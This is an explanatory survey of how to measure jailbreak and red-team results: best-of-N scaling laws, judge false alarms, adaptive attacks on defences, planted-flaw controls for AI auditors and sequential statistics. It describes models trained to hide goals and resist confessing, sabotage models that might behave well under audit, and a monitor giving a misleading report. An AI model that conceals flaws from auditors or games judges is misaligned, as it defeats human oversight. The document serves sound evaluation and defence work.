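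In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose SABER, a method for estimating how success probabilities vary across goals. SABER assumes that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average probability is α / (α + β), and a small α means that many goals have probabilities close to zero. SABER finds the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. If a goal has no successes in 100 attempts, this counts as evidence that its probability is low but not necessarily zero.

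A goal with success probability p remains unreached after N attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives the share of goals still unreached. For large N, the result simplifies to a scaling law:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The term in square brackets doesn't depend on N, so α alone sets how fast the unreached share shrinks. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by 10^(−α), which is 0.43 when α is 0.37 and 0.69 when α is 0.16. The paper says at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly with N, but its formula implies that risk grows slowly.

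Feng and colleagues mainly use an "anchored" version, which starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and takes only α from the fitted distribution:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

Suppose a tester reaches 75% of goals within 100 attempts and α is 0.37. At 1,000 attempts, the unreached share should fall from 25% to about 11% (25% × 0.43), so the predicted ASR is 89%.

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using every combination of three attack methods, two targets and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the real ASR@1000, then predicted it from a random 100 of those attempts. The anchored predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by about 6 at worst. The shortcut was off by 12.04 points on average. The formula can also estimate how many attempts a tester needs to reach a chosen share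 of goals. In one case, it predicted 466 attempts to reach 95% of goals, and the actual number was 484.

For a fixed total number of attempts, it is usually better to test more goals with fewer attempts at each. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. One result was borderline and two failed, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to an unusual number of goals with success rates near 0% or 100%. The distribution implies that every goal will eventually be reached, which may be false if, say, a filter always blocks certain requests. In the paper's extension, a fraction π of goals is unreachable, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π. This fraction is hard to estimate because 100 failed attempts look much the same whether the true probability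 of success is zero or one in 10,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the scaling law. Its model of repeated attacks, tested on five open models, uses a log-normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard goals than the Beta. The share of goals not yet reached then shrinks faster and faster on a logarithmic scale instead of following a fixed α. If so, SABER's predictions should be too low at large budgets, and Feng and colleagues report that their remaining errors are mostly underestimates. Unreachable goals would instead make the predictions too high. Good evidence supports using SABER to extrapolate from 100 attempts to 1,000, but a prediction for 100,000 would depend heavily on which distribution is right.

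Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse as attempts accumulate. They compared ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that gets round refusals, with a method that randomly changes letters and capitalization. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM was ahead after one attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th. By 1,000 attempts, ADV-LLM had reached 75% of goals and the random changes 93%. The fitted values of α were 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the random changes. ADV-LLM's fitted distribution is concentrated near both 0 and 1, which means it reached some goals almost immediately and made little progress on others.

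Crossings like this also appeared when He and colleagues varied the limit on target calls. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ranking of target models by robustness also changed when attacks sampled more responses. A company that relies on single-attempt ASR can therefore choose the wrong model if its likely attackers will try hundreds of times.

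### When attempts are not independent

SABER assumes that, for any one goal, all attempts are independent and have the same probability of success. This fits its experiments, in which every attempt started afresh. An adaptive tester breaks the assumption, because it uses what happened in attempt 29 to choose attempt 30. The general formula is

ASR@k for one goal = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

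where pⱼ is the probability that attempt j succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. Suppose a tester has a 1% chance on each of its first ten attempts, then works out what the target is sensitive to and has a 5% chance on each of the next 90. It will succeed within 100 attempts 99% of the time. An auditor who extrapolated from the first ten would predict 63%. The error can also go the other way, if a tester tries its best ideas first and then runs out. Biroli likewise excludes attacks that refine their prompts step by step.

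An auditor can still use SABER by treating a whole adaptive search as one attempt. If the tester starts each search with no memory of the others, the searches are independent, and p is the probability that one complete search succeeds. Ten searches of 30 turns each could then support a prediction for 100 such searches, but not for one search of 300 turns, which the auditor would have to run.

### Best of 392 against a single sample

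Sometimes a gap between two attack methods comes mostly from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an established one, GCG. Huang's method sends the same request repeatedly while varying the target's sampling settings, such as temperature. It collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it was a success. GCG took 500 steps to optimize a string of text added to the request, but then got only one response to the final version.

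The 0.89 therefore estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single response is. These are different quantities, so the gap doesn't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, by using 392 of the 500 strings it produced along the way.

To test the effect of the sampling settings, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but more of them moved from almost no chance to a small one, which makes a success more likely over repeated attempts. Most of the increase came from combining more random output with many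 attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings made the models more vulnerable.

Sending unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each gave the success rate of 0.83 mentioned earlier, which is a baseline for judging attacks. In the study that supplied the requests, Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request. The best method scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but they make it doubtful that even the best method did much better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

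A search should therefore beat resampling at the same budget before anyone credits the tester with skill. The company could run another 400 conversations with the coding agent in which a scripted user asks for the deletion in the same words every time. If the agent deletes the backups about as often as it did with the adaptive tester, adapting contributed little, and the result mainly reflects the agent's randomness. One run of each would be too few to tell, so the company should repeat both the search and the control. The target's temperature and other settings should be the same in both. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a harder baseline that randomly changes the prompt each time.

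A baseline given an equal number of calls can be very different from one given equal computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* reports that one step of prompt optimization can take up to about 100 times as much computation as sampling a 256-token response. At that ratio, 500 optimization steps use as much computation as sampling 50,000 such responses.

### How judge errors enter the score

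So far, every success has been real, but in practice a judge decides what counts. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR for one response per goal:

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, not SABER's α. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures by the target that the judge flags. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. The first term is the contribution from failures the judge catches, and the second is the contribution from its false alarms.

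Their example from earlier, in which two systems both fail half the time but score 0.46 and 0.60, implies these error rates:

- First system: TPR 0.76 and FPR 0.16, so 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Second system: TPR 0.90 and FPR 0.30, so 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

An auditor who knows the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

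α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. To estimate TPR and FPR, the auditor needs people to label a sample of responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the two rates are close together, because the denominator is then near zero. Reusing error rates measured on one model for another also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on both. In the example, applying the first system's rates to the second would give a "corrected" score of 0.73, which is further from 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.60.

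### How search multiplies false alarms

A false positive rate that hardly matters for one response can greatly inflate the ASR over many attempts. Suppose a target never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its responses. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, so the auditor would report an ASR of about 39% instead of zero.

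| Judge's false positive rate | Apparent ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Missed successes do less damage than false alarms, because the tester can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the judge misses half of the successes, the tester still has a more than 99% chance of recording a success within 100 attempts. Trying again doesn't correct a false alarm, because most searches stop at the first flag.

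False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags on safer targets. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%. If a target fails on 5% of attempts, about 90% of the flags will be correct. If it fails on 0.1%, only about 15% will be. The share of flags that are correct is called the judge's precision, and an auditor who measures it on a target that fails often can't assume that it holds for one that rarely fails.

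The table assumes that errors are independent, but *ATTCK-R* (2026) cautions that real errors are probably correlated, since a judge that misreads one conversation may misread similar ones. Correlation slows the growth of false alarms for the same reason that variation between goals slows the growth of real successes. In the extreme case, a judge always misreads responses to 0.5% of the goals and never misreads the others, so the apparent ASR stays at 0.5% however long the search lasts. *ATTCK-R* also notes that errors during a search change the conversations themselves. A tester that receives a mistaken score may abandon a good approach or pursue a useless one, and correcting the final verdict won't recover the conversation that accurate scores would have produced.

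*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large the problem can be. Its researchers ran five attack methods on four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. The human labelers agreed that 1,437 of them, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper's text says 22% were harmless, but its counts show that 22% were harmful.) Best-of-N, one of the five methods, made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its success rate fell from the highest of all the methods to the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

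The title refers to four other judges, which did little better than chance on a balanced set of these responses. They may do better on ordinary output, because the set left out everything the first judge had labeled safe, including the many plain refusals. But flagged responses determine an ASR, so the finding does apply to the cases an auditor would report.

Some judges also give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues asked judges for ten verdicts on each response and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using one verdict. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removed the difference. A temperature of zero makes the score easier to reproduce but no more accurate, because the judge repeats the same mistakes. Requiring ten out of ten isn't necessarily more accurate either, since it discards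 harmful responses that the judge sometimes misses.

### Testers that optimize against the judge

Random search finds the judge's mistakes by accident, but a tester that uses the judge's scores to choose its next move, or trains on them, can learn to cause those mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat as the attacks optimized their prompts. Similarly, two of Rosu and Wang's reward schemes taught an auditing model to manufacture alarming findings.

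Optimizing against a flawed judge can still uncover real failures. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an attack trained on a judge's scores. Its success rate fell after a correction based on human labels but remained clearly higher than the untrained version's. The training had therefore both exploited some of the judge's mistakes and found more harmful responses, two effects that only the human labels could separate.

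The usual remedy is to score the final results with a second judge that played no part in the search. If the first judge produces false alarms on 39% of goals and the second wrongly confirms a tenth of them, the apparent ASR falls to about 4%. This works only if the two judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which several judges were almost unanimously wrong. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that classifiers built for the task and general language models used as judges err in opposite directions. A general model could be misled by a refusal placed before harmful content. One judge of each type should therefore catch more errors than two similar ones. If the tester starts using the second judge's scores in the search, the auditor will need a third judge.

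People still need to check some of the results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If people find that a fraction h of flagged responses are truly harmful, and a goal has K of them, the probability that at least one is real is

1 − (1 − h)ᴷ

Averaging this over all the goals gives a corrected ASR. With h at 22%, a goal with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success, and a goal with ten has a 92% chance. The formula again assumes independent errors. If the judge has misunderstood the goal, all ten flags may be wrong, so someone should read a few responses for each goal before relying on the formula. The auditor should estimate h separately for each target and tester, and also have people read a sample of unflagged responses to see what the judge missed.

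Validating the judge in advance can't replace these checks in a long search. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1% over 100 attempts, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about 0.01% per response. Showing that with 95% confidence would require the judge to score about 30,000 acceptable responses without a false alarm. By comparison, reading up to five flagged responses per goal in an audit with 200 goals means reading at most 1,000 responses.

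## Checking that the tester is strong enough

Suppose the tester had held 400 conversations with the coding agent and never got it to delete the backups. The agent may be safe, or the tester may have been too weak to find the flaw. A confirmed deletion, however, would show a real flaw even if the tester were weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes the same asymmetry in research on defences, where an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that none does.

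How much a failed search should reassure the company depends on how the tester does against other targets. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, writes q₁ for the probability that a test brings out the failure when the target is flawed, and q₀ for the probability when the target is acceptable. If the test finds nothing, the odds that the target is flawed change as follows:

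odds after = odds before × (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a search that finds no failure divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is instead 85%, it divides them by only 1.5, because the tester records failures against nearly every target and its result does little to distinguish the two kinds. Auditors often make the mistake of assuming that q₁ is high when nobody has measured it.

### Defences that passed their own tests

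This mistake has long been common in image recognition research. An imperceptible change to a photograph can make a classifier misidentify the object in it. Researchers have proposed many defences that looked strong in their original tests, but later tests have broken most of them.

The usual tester is a program that follows the classifier's gradient, which indicates how changing each pixel would affect the answer. Some defences make the gradient useless but leave the classifier as easy to fool as before. The program gets stuck, and its low success rate makes the classifier look robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but seven relied on useless gradients. Attacks designed to allow for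 this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model in each original paper. The remaining two defences trained the classifier on manipulated images. One of them still classified 47% of attacked images correctly, and the attacks did not refute the claims made for it.

The paper also lists five signs that an attack isn't working properly. For example, an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't, and random guessing shouldn't find examples that a directed search missed. Auditors of language models can make similar checks. If a tester does worse with 50 attempts than with ten, or worse when it knows the target's system prompt, and chance can't explain the difference, something is wrong with the tester. A tester that passes these checks may still be too weak. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of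 Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some defences with useless gradients show none of them.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such failures to write *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences rather than a new set of tests. Its main requirement is that every test be adapted to the defence, meaning that someone who knows how the defence works tries as hard as possible to defeat it. It calls other tests "of very limited utility". It also recommends doubling the length of an attack to see whether it finds more adversarial examples, removing the defence to confirm that the attack then succeeds, and trying any new attack on deliberately broken models. The guide describes its checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

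"Adaptive" means something different in that literature than in most audits of language models. A tester can base every message on the target's last reply without accounting for the target's defences. If a filter blocks the coding agent's dangerous commands, a tester that doesn't know about the filter may use its whole budget persuading an agent that was already willing to issue them.

By 2020, designers were adapting their tests to nearly all new defences, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and got round all of them. Many of the designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without working out what the new one required. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and needed no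 new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show that every published defence would fail. But they reported every defence they chose, and the designers of 12 accepted the findings (those of the other didn't reply).

The same pattern has appeared in research on language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

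### Standard tests and tailored tests

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate an adapted attack, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. If every defence needs an expert to design its test, readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a good defence or an expert who ran out of ideas.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard test that runs four different attacks with fixed settings, so its results don't depend on the skill of the person running it. Croce and Hein tried it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. All but two of the models were less robust than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them accuracy under attack was more than 10% lower. A fixed test could do better than the designers' own tests because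 many of those had been so weak. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used AutoAttack to build *RobustBench*, a public ranking with more than 120 entries. They excluded three kinds of defence that tend to stop standard attacks without making the model more robust, such as those that add randomness to the classifier. They acknowledge that this may bias the ranking, but they preferred reliable results to covering every defence. The software flags results that may be unreliable, and the researchers then try further attacks and invite outsiders to do the same. A separate column gives each model's lowest accuracy under any attack tried so far. For the model in first place, this was 66.56%, compared with 66.58% under AutoAttack.

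The gap is sometimes much larger. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence, automating part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed an expert. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it was about as strong or slightly stronger. A standard test can therefore be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on the defence, and nobody can tell which without trying a tailored test.

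A tailored test reveals more about one target but makes it harder to compare targets. Suppose a standard tester achieves 10% of its goals against one agent and 20% against another. A team then spends a week studying the first agent's filter and achieves 60%. The 60% is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do to the first agent, but it doesn't show that the second agent is safer, because nobody has spent a week on it. Even if the team spent a week on each agent, the comparison could still be unfair because the team might know more about one agent's design.

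An auditor can follow RobustBench and report two results for each target. One comes from a standard tester run with the same settings on every target, and the other is the best result anyone has achieved against it, with a description of the work involved. The standard result can be used to compare targets, at least until developers start training against that tester. The best result shows how far off the standard one might be. Running several testers on every target can also show how much the testers differ in strength.

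### Planting flaws for the tester to find

Evaluators can estimate q₁ by running the tester on a positive control, a target with a known flaw, and measuring how often it finds the flaw. This is a more direct check than doubling the budget, which won't reveal a tester's weakness if the tester would never try the right approach.

A positive control can also reveal that the test equipment is broken. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), which covers a different kind of neural network audit, accepts a clean result only if the audit also detects faults deliberately inserted into the same loaded copy of the model. Language-model audits need this check too. If a software error stops the coding agent's delete command from running, the judge will see no deletions however badly the agent behaves.

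Anthropic tested three AI auditors this way in July 2025. The first had to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to keep it secret, a task that three of four human teams had completed in an earlier study. The AI auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts. Running many copies at once and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used the same model while developing this auditor, so both figures may be too high for unfamiliar targets. The second auditor wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third looked for any concerning behaviour and uncovered seven of ten planted ones, but it produced many transcripts that a person had to read.

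Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of positive controls. They started with one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- Transcript training used 3,000 conversations in which the model showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
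- Document training used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method reduced confessions from about 51% of test prompts to 2% for models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% for models trained on transcripts. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

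The tester was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with a list of ten guesses. A run succeeded if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best additional tool, which had a second model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, it succeeded in 58.0%. Another tool altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Targets altered in this way often admitted to faults that they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

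Giving the agent the results of a Petri audit also lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but changed which flaws it found. It identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without Petri. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 runs to 37. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and its developers didn't design them to cover every flaw. A tester may therefore be strong for one kind of flaw and weak for another, so an auditor needs a positive control for each kind that a clean report is meant to rule out.

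The way the researchers planted the flaw mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models with document training and the milder protection against confessing, but only 22.2% on models with transcript training and the stronger protection. On that harder group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. With the plain-text tool, which did best overall, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easier group. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this tool suits models that learned their behaviour from documents.

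At these rates, a single failed investigation proves little. Suppose a company puts the chance that a model has one of these flaws at 50%, and suppose the tester never reports a flaw that isn't there. By Kaur's formula, a failed run with ordinary conversation lowers that chance to 39%, and a failed run with the best tool lowers it to 30%. If the model resembles the hardest group, the chance falls only to 44%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because AuditBench has an answer key, whereas an auditor of a real model would get ten guesses without knowing which, if any, was right.

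### Why planted flaws may mislead

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit than models whose flaws develop during ordinary training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small part of it in ways researchers can recognize, whereas a natural flaw might be more diffuse. The large difference between their two planting methods adds to the concern, because nobody knows which method, if either, produces flaws like those in future models. A tester's success rate on one kind of control may therefore not apply to a real target.

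Planted flaws could also be harder to find than natural ones if researchers train the model to hide them. Few developers would deliberately train a model to hide its flattery. But if a tester can't find planted flaws, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no flaws. Even a tester that finds them may miss a flaw that no researcher thought to plant.

A model that recognizes an audit and behaves well until it is over would cause a more serious problem. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their three sabotage models to hide, so catching all three doesn't show that the same audit would catch a saboteur that hid. Kaur points out more generally that the measured q₁ will be too high if the real target behaves differently under test and the control doesn't.

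Treutlein and colleagues also included two benign models as negative controls, which help to estimate q₀. The human auditor, who didn't know which models were which, was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was sabotaging the company and less than 50% confident that either benign model was. The benign models generally behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, and one gave a clearly misleading report while acting as a monitor. This made the task harder, since the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones. But two negative controls are too few to show how often the auditor would accuse a sound model.

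The company could train several copies of the coding agent to delete backups under different conditions, such as when a disk is nearly full or when a customer mentions a competitor. It should mix these with unaltered copies and give them all, unlabeled, to a tester with the same tools and budget as in the real audit. The people who plant the flaws shouldn't write the tester's instructions. If the tester finds the flaw in only two of ten altered copies, a clean report on the real agent is weak evidence that it has no such flaw.

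### What zero failures supports

When a test consists of independent trials, a result with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n (the rule of three). With no failures in 300 trials, the failure rate is below about 1% at that confidence level.

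The number of trials needed grows quickly for rarer failures. These figures come from Kaur:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Trials needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. It could provide good evidence that a failure rate is below 1%, but it would usually miss a rate of 0.1%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. The guide therefore recommends searching for failures deliberately, and adds that if a powerful adversary can't make a system fail, it is unlikely to fail by accident.

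For claims about rates, finding no failures can be stronger evidence than finding one. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a target tested with 520 prompts, that it fails 1% of the time and that it fails 0.5% of the time. No failures would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Exactly one failure would still favour it by about 7 to 1, because a target with the higher rate should have failed about five times. The asymmetry between finding a failure and finding none is strongest for claims that something never happens.

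Kaur sets three conditions for inferring from a test how a model will behave in use. The test needs enough trials, its inputs must represent the situations in which people will use the model, and good results must carry over to new wordings and new kinds of attack. The rule of three addresses only the first condition, and only if the trials are independent.

Prompts often aren't independent, because many lists contain groups of variations on the same request. If the prompts come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard adjustment divides the number of prompts by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. Three hundred prompts then give about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the grouping for the final figure.

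An adaptive search again counts as one trial, however many messages it contains. If the company counts its 400 clean conversations separately, it will report a failure rate below 0.75%. But if the tester used what it learned from each conversation in the next, the company has one trial. At 95% confidence, one clean trial shows only that such searches succeed less than 95% of the time. Ten independent searches that each started afresh and found nothing would lower that limit to 26%.

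The limit also applies only to the distribution the trials came from. An agent that fails only on long spreadsheets could pass 300 trials with short ones and still fail most customers if their spreadsheets are long. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the messages. So the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks, which the comparison didn't cover.

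For very rare harms, enlarging the benchmark may not be realistic. Kaur calculates that if a failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't double the odds in favour of a model with half that rate. A tester that is good at telling flawed models from acceptable ones can provide much more evidence per trial, but only if controls have established how good it is.

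### When the search stops

Many searches stop at the first failure. This is enough to show that the model can fail, but it leaves the failure rate very uncertain. If every conversation had the same independent chance of failure and the first failure came in the 400th, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 110. A tester who stops there also never looks for a second flaw, which might be worse.

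Others stop when time runs out. A deadline set in advance does little harm if clean conversations and failures take equally long, but some failures appear only late in a conversation. If the agent tends to delete files after the 25th turn and the deadline cuts off many conversations at the 20th, those conversations will look clean. The auditor should report them as unfinished, not count them as clean, and note that the finished ones may be the easier cases.

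The worst practice is to keep restarting until the result looks good. Suppose a developer wants 300 clean trials in a row, and after each failure patches the agent and restarts the count. If the patches do nothing and the agent fails 1% of the time, each run has a 4.9% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean run in 20 is 63%. Restarting is legitimate if the patch really changed the agent, but the auditor should report every earlier run. The new run should also include new probes, since a patch may block only the probes that worked before.

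Less obvious versions of this problem arise whenever interim results influence the decision to stop. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand financial charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because of budget limits or interim results. Ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, so their error rates don't hold when evaluators do this. Bayesian methods don't automatically solve the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that stopping rules leave one common Bayesian measure of evidence unaffected only under specific conditions.

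The review describes an alternative, anytime-valid inference, which lets the auditor look at the results after every trial and stop whenever they like. It treats a test as a series of bets against the hypothesis the auditor hopes to reject. The bets are fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

Suppose the company wants to reject the hypothesis that the agent fails at least 1% of the time. It starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each trial being clean:

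1. Before each trial, it stakes half of its money and keeps the other half.
2. If the trial is clean, the stake grows by a factor of 1/0.99, so the total rises by about 0.5%.
3. If the agent fails, the company loses the stake and keeps the other half.

At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the company breaks even on average, and at any higher rate it loses. So if the rate is 1% or more, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks its total. If it reaches $20, it can reject that hypothesis at the usual 5% level. This takes 595 clean trials, and each failure along the way adds about 138 more. Staking everything each time would take only 299 clean trials, the same as the fixed-sample test, but a single failure would lose all the money. Starting again with a new $1 after a loss would break the 1-in-20 guarantee, just as restarting the count did for the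 developer.

The auditor still has to choose the right unit for each bet. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* bets on whole independent episodes, because results within an episode depend on one another. In an adaptive audit, this means one bet per independent search.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies sequential testing to the asymmetry, using two competing hypotheses. The first is that the model has no failures, and a single confirmed failure rejects it. The second is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find a failure, and a long enough run without one can reject it. Rejecting the second hypothesis shows that this strategy won't find a failure in this model. That doesn't show the model is sound unless the strategy would have found any failure that exists.

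## Separating the tester's strength from the target's vulnerability

A success rate from one tester on one target depends on both. If a tester reaches half of its goals against the coding agent, the agent may be easy to break or the tester may be very good. Running more goals with the same pair gives a more precise success rate but doesn't show which explanation is right. The auditor also needs results from other testers on the same agent and from the same tester on other agents.

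The simplest way to divide the credit is an additive model:

logit(P) = tester strength + target vulnerability − goal difficulty

P is the probability that the tester reaches the goal, and logit(P) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). The model extends the one that examiners use in adaptive testing by adding a term for the tester, so a total of 1 still means a 73% chance of success and a total of −1 means 27%.

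Suppose all the goals have a difficulty of zero. A strong tester, with a strength of 2, probes target A, which has a vulnerability of −2. The sum is zero, so the tester succeeds 50% of the time. A weak tester, with a strength of 0, probes target B, which has a vulnerability of −1, and succeeds 27% of the time. Anyone who saw only these two results would think A was easier to break. The model gives the opposite answer once both testers probe both targets:

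| | Target A (−2) | Target B (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong tester (2) | 50% | 73% |
| Weak tester (0) | 12% | 27% |

With either tester, the odds of a failure are about 2.7 times as high for B as for A.

### Harsh and lenient examiners

Examination boards have the same problem when different people mark different candidates. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, proposed what is now known as the many-facet Rasch model:

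ln(P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)) = ability − task difficulty − examiner severity − step k

The left side is the log-odds of getting one mark rather than the mark just below it, and the last term lets some steps on the marking scale be harder to reach than others. With only two marks, pass and fail, the equation has the same form as the audit model. The examiner's term has a minus sign because a severe examiner lowers marks, whereas a strong tester raises the failure rate.

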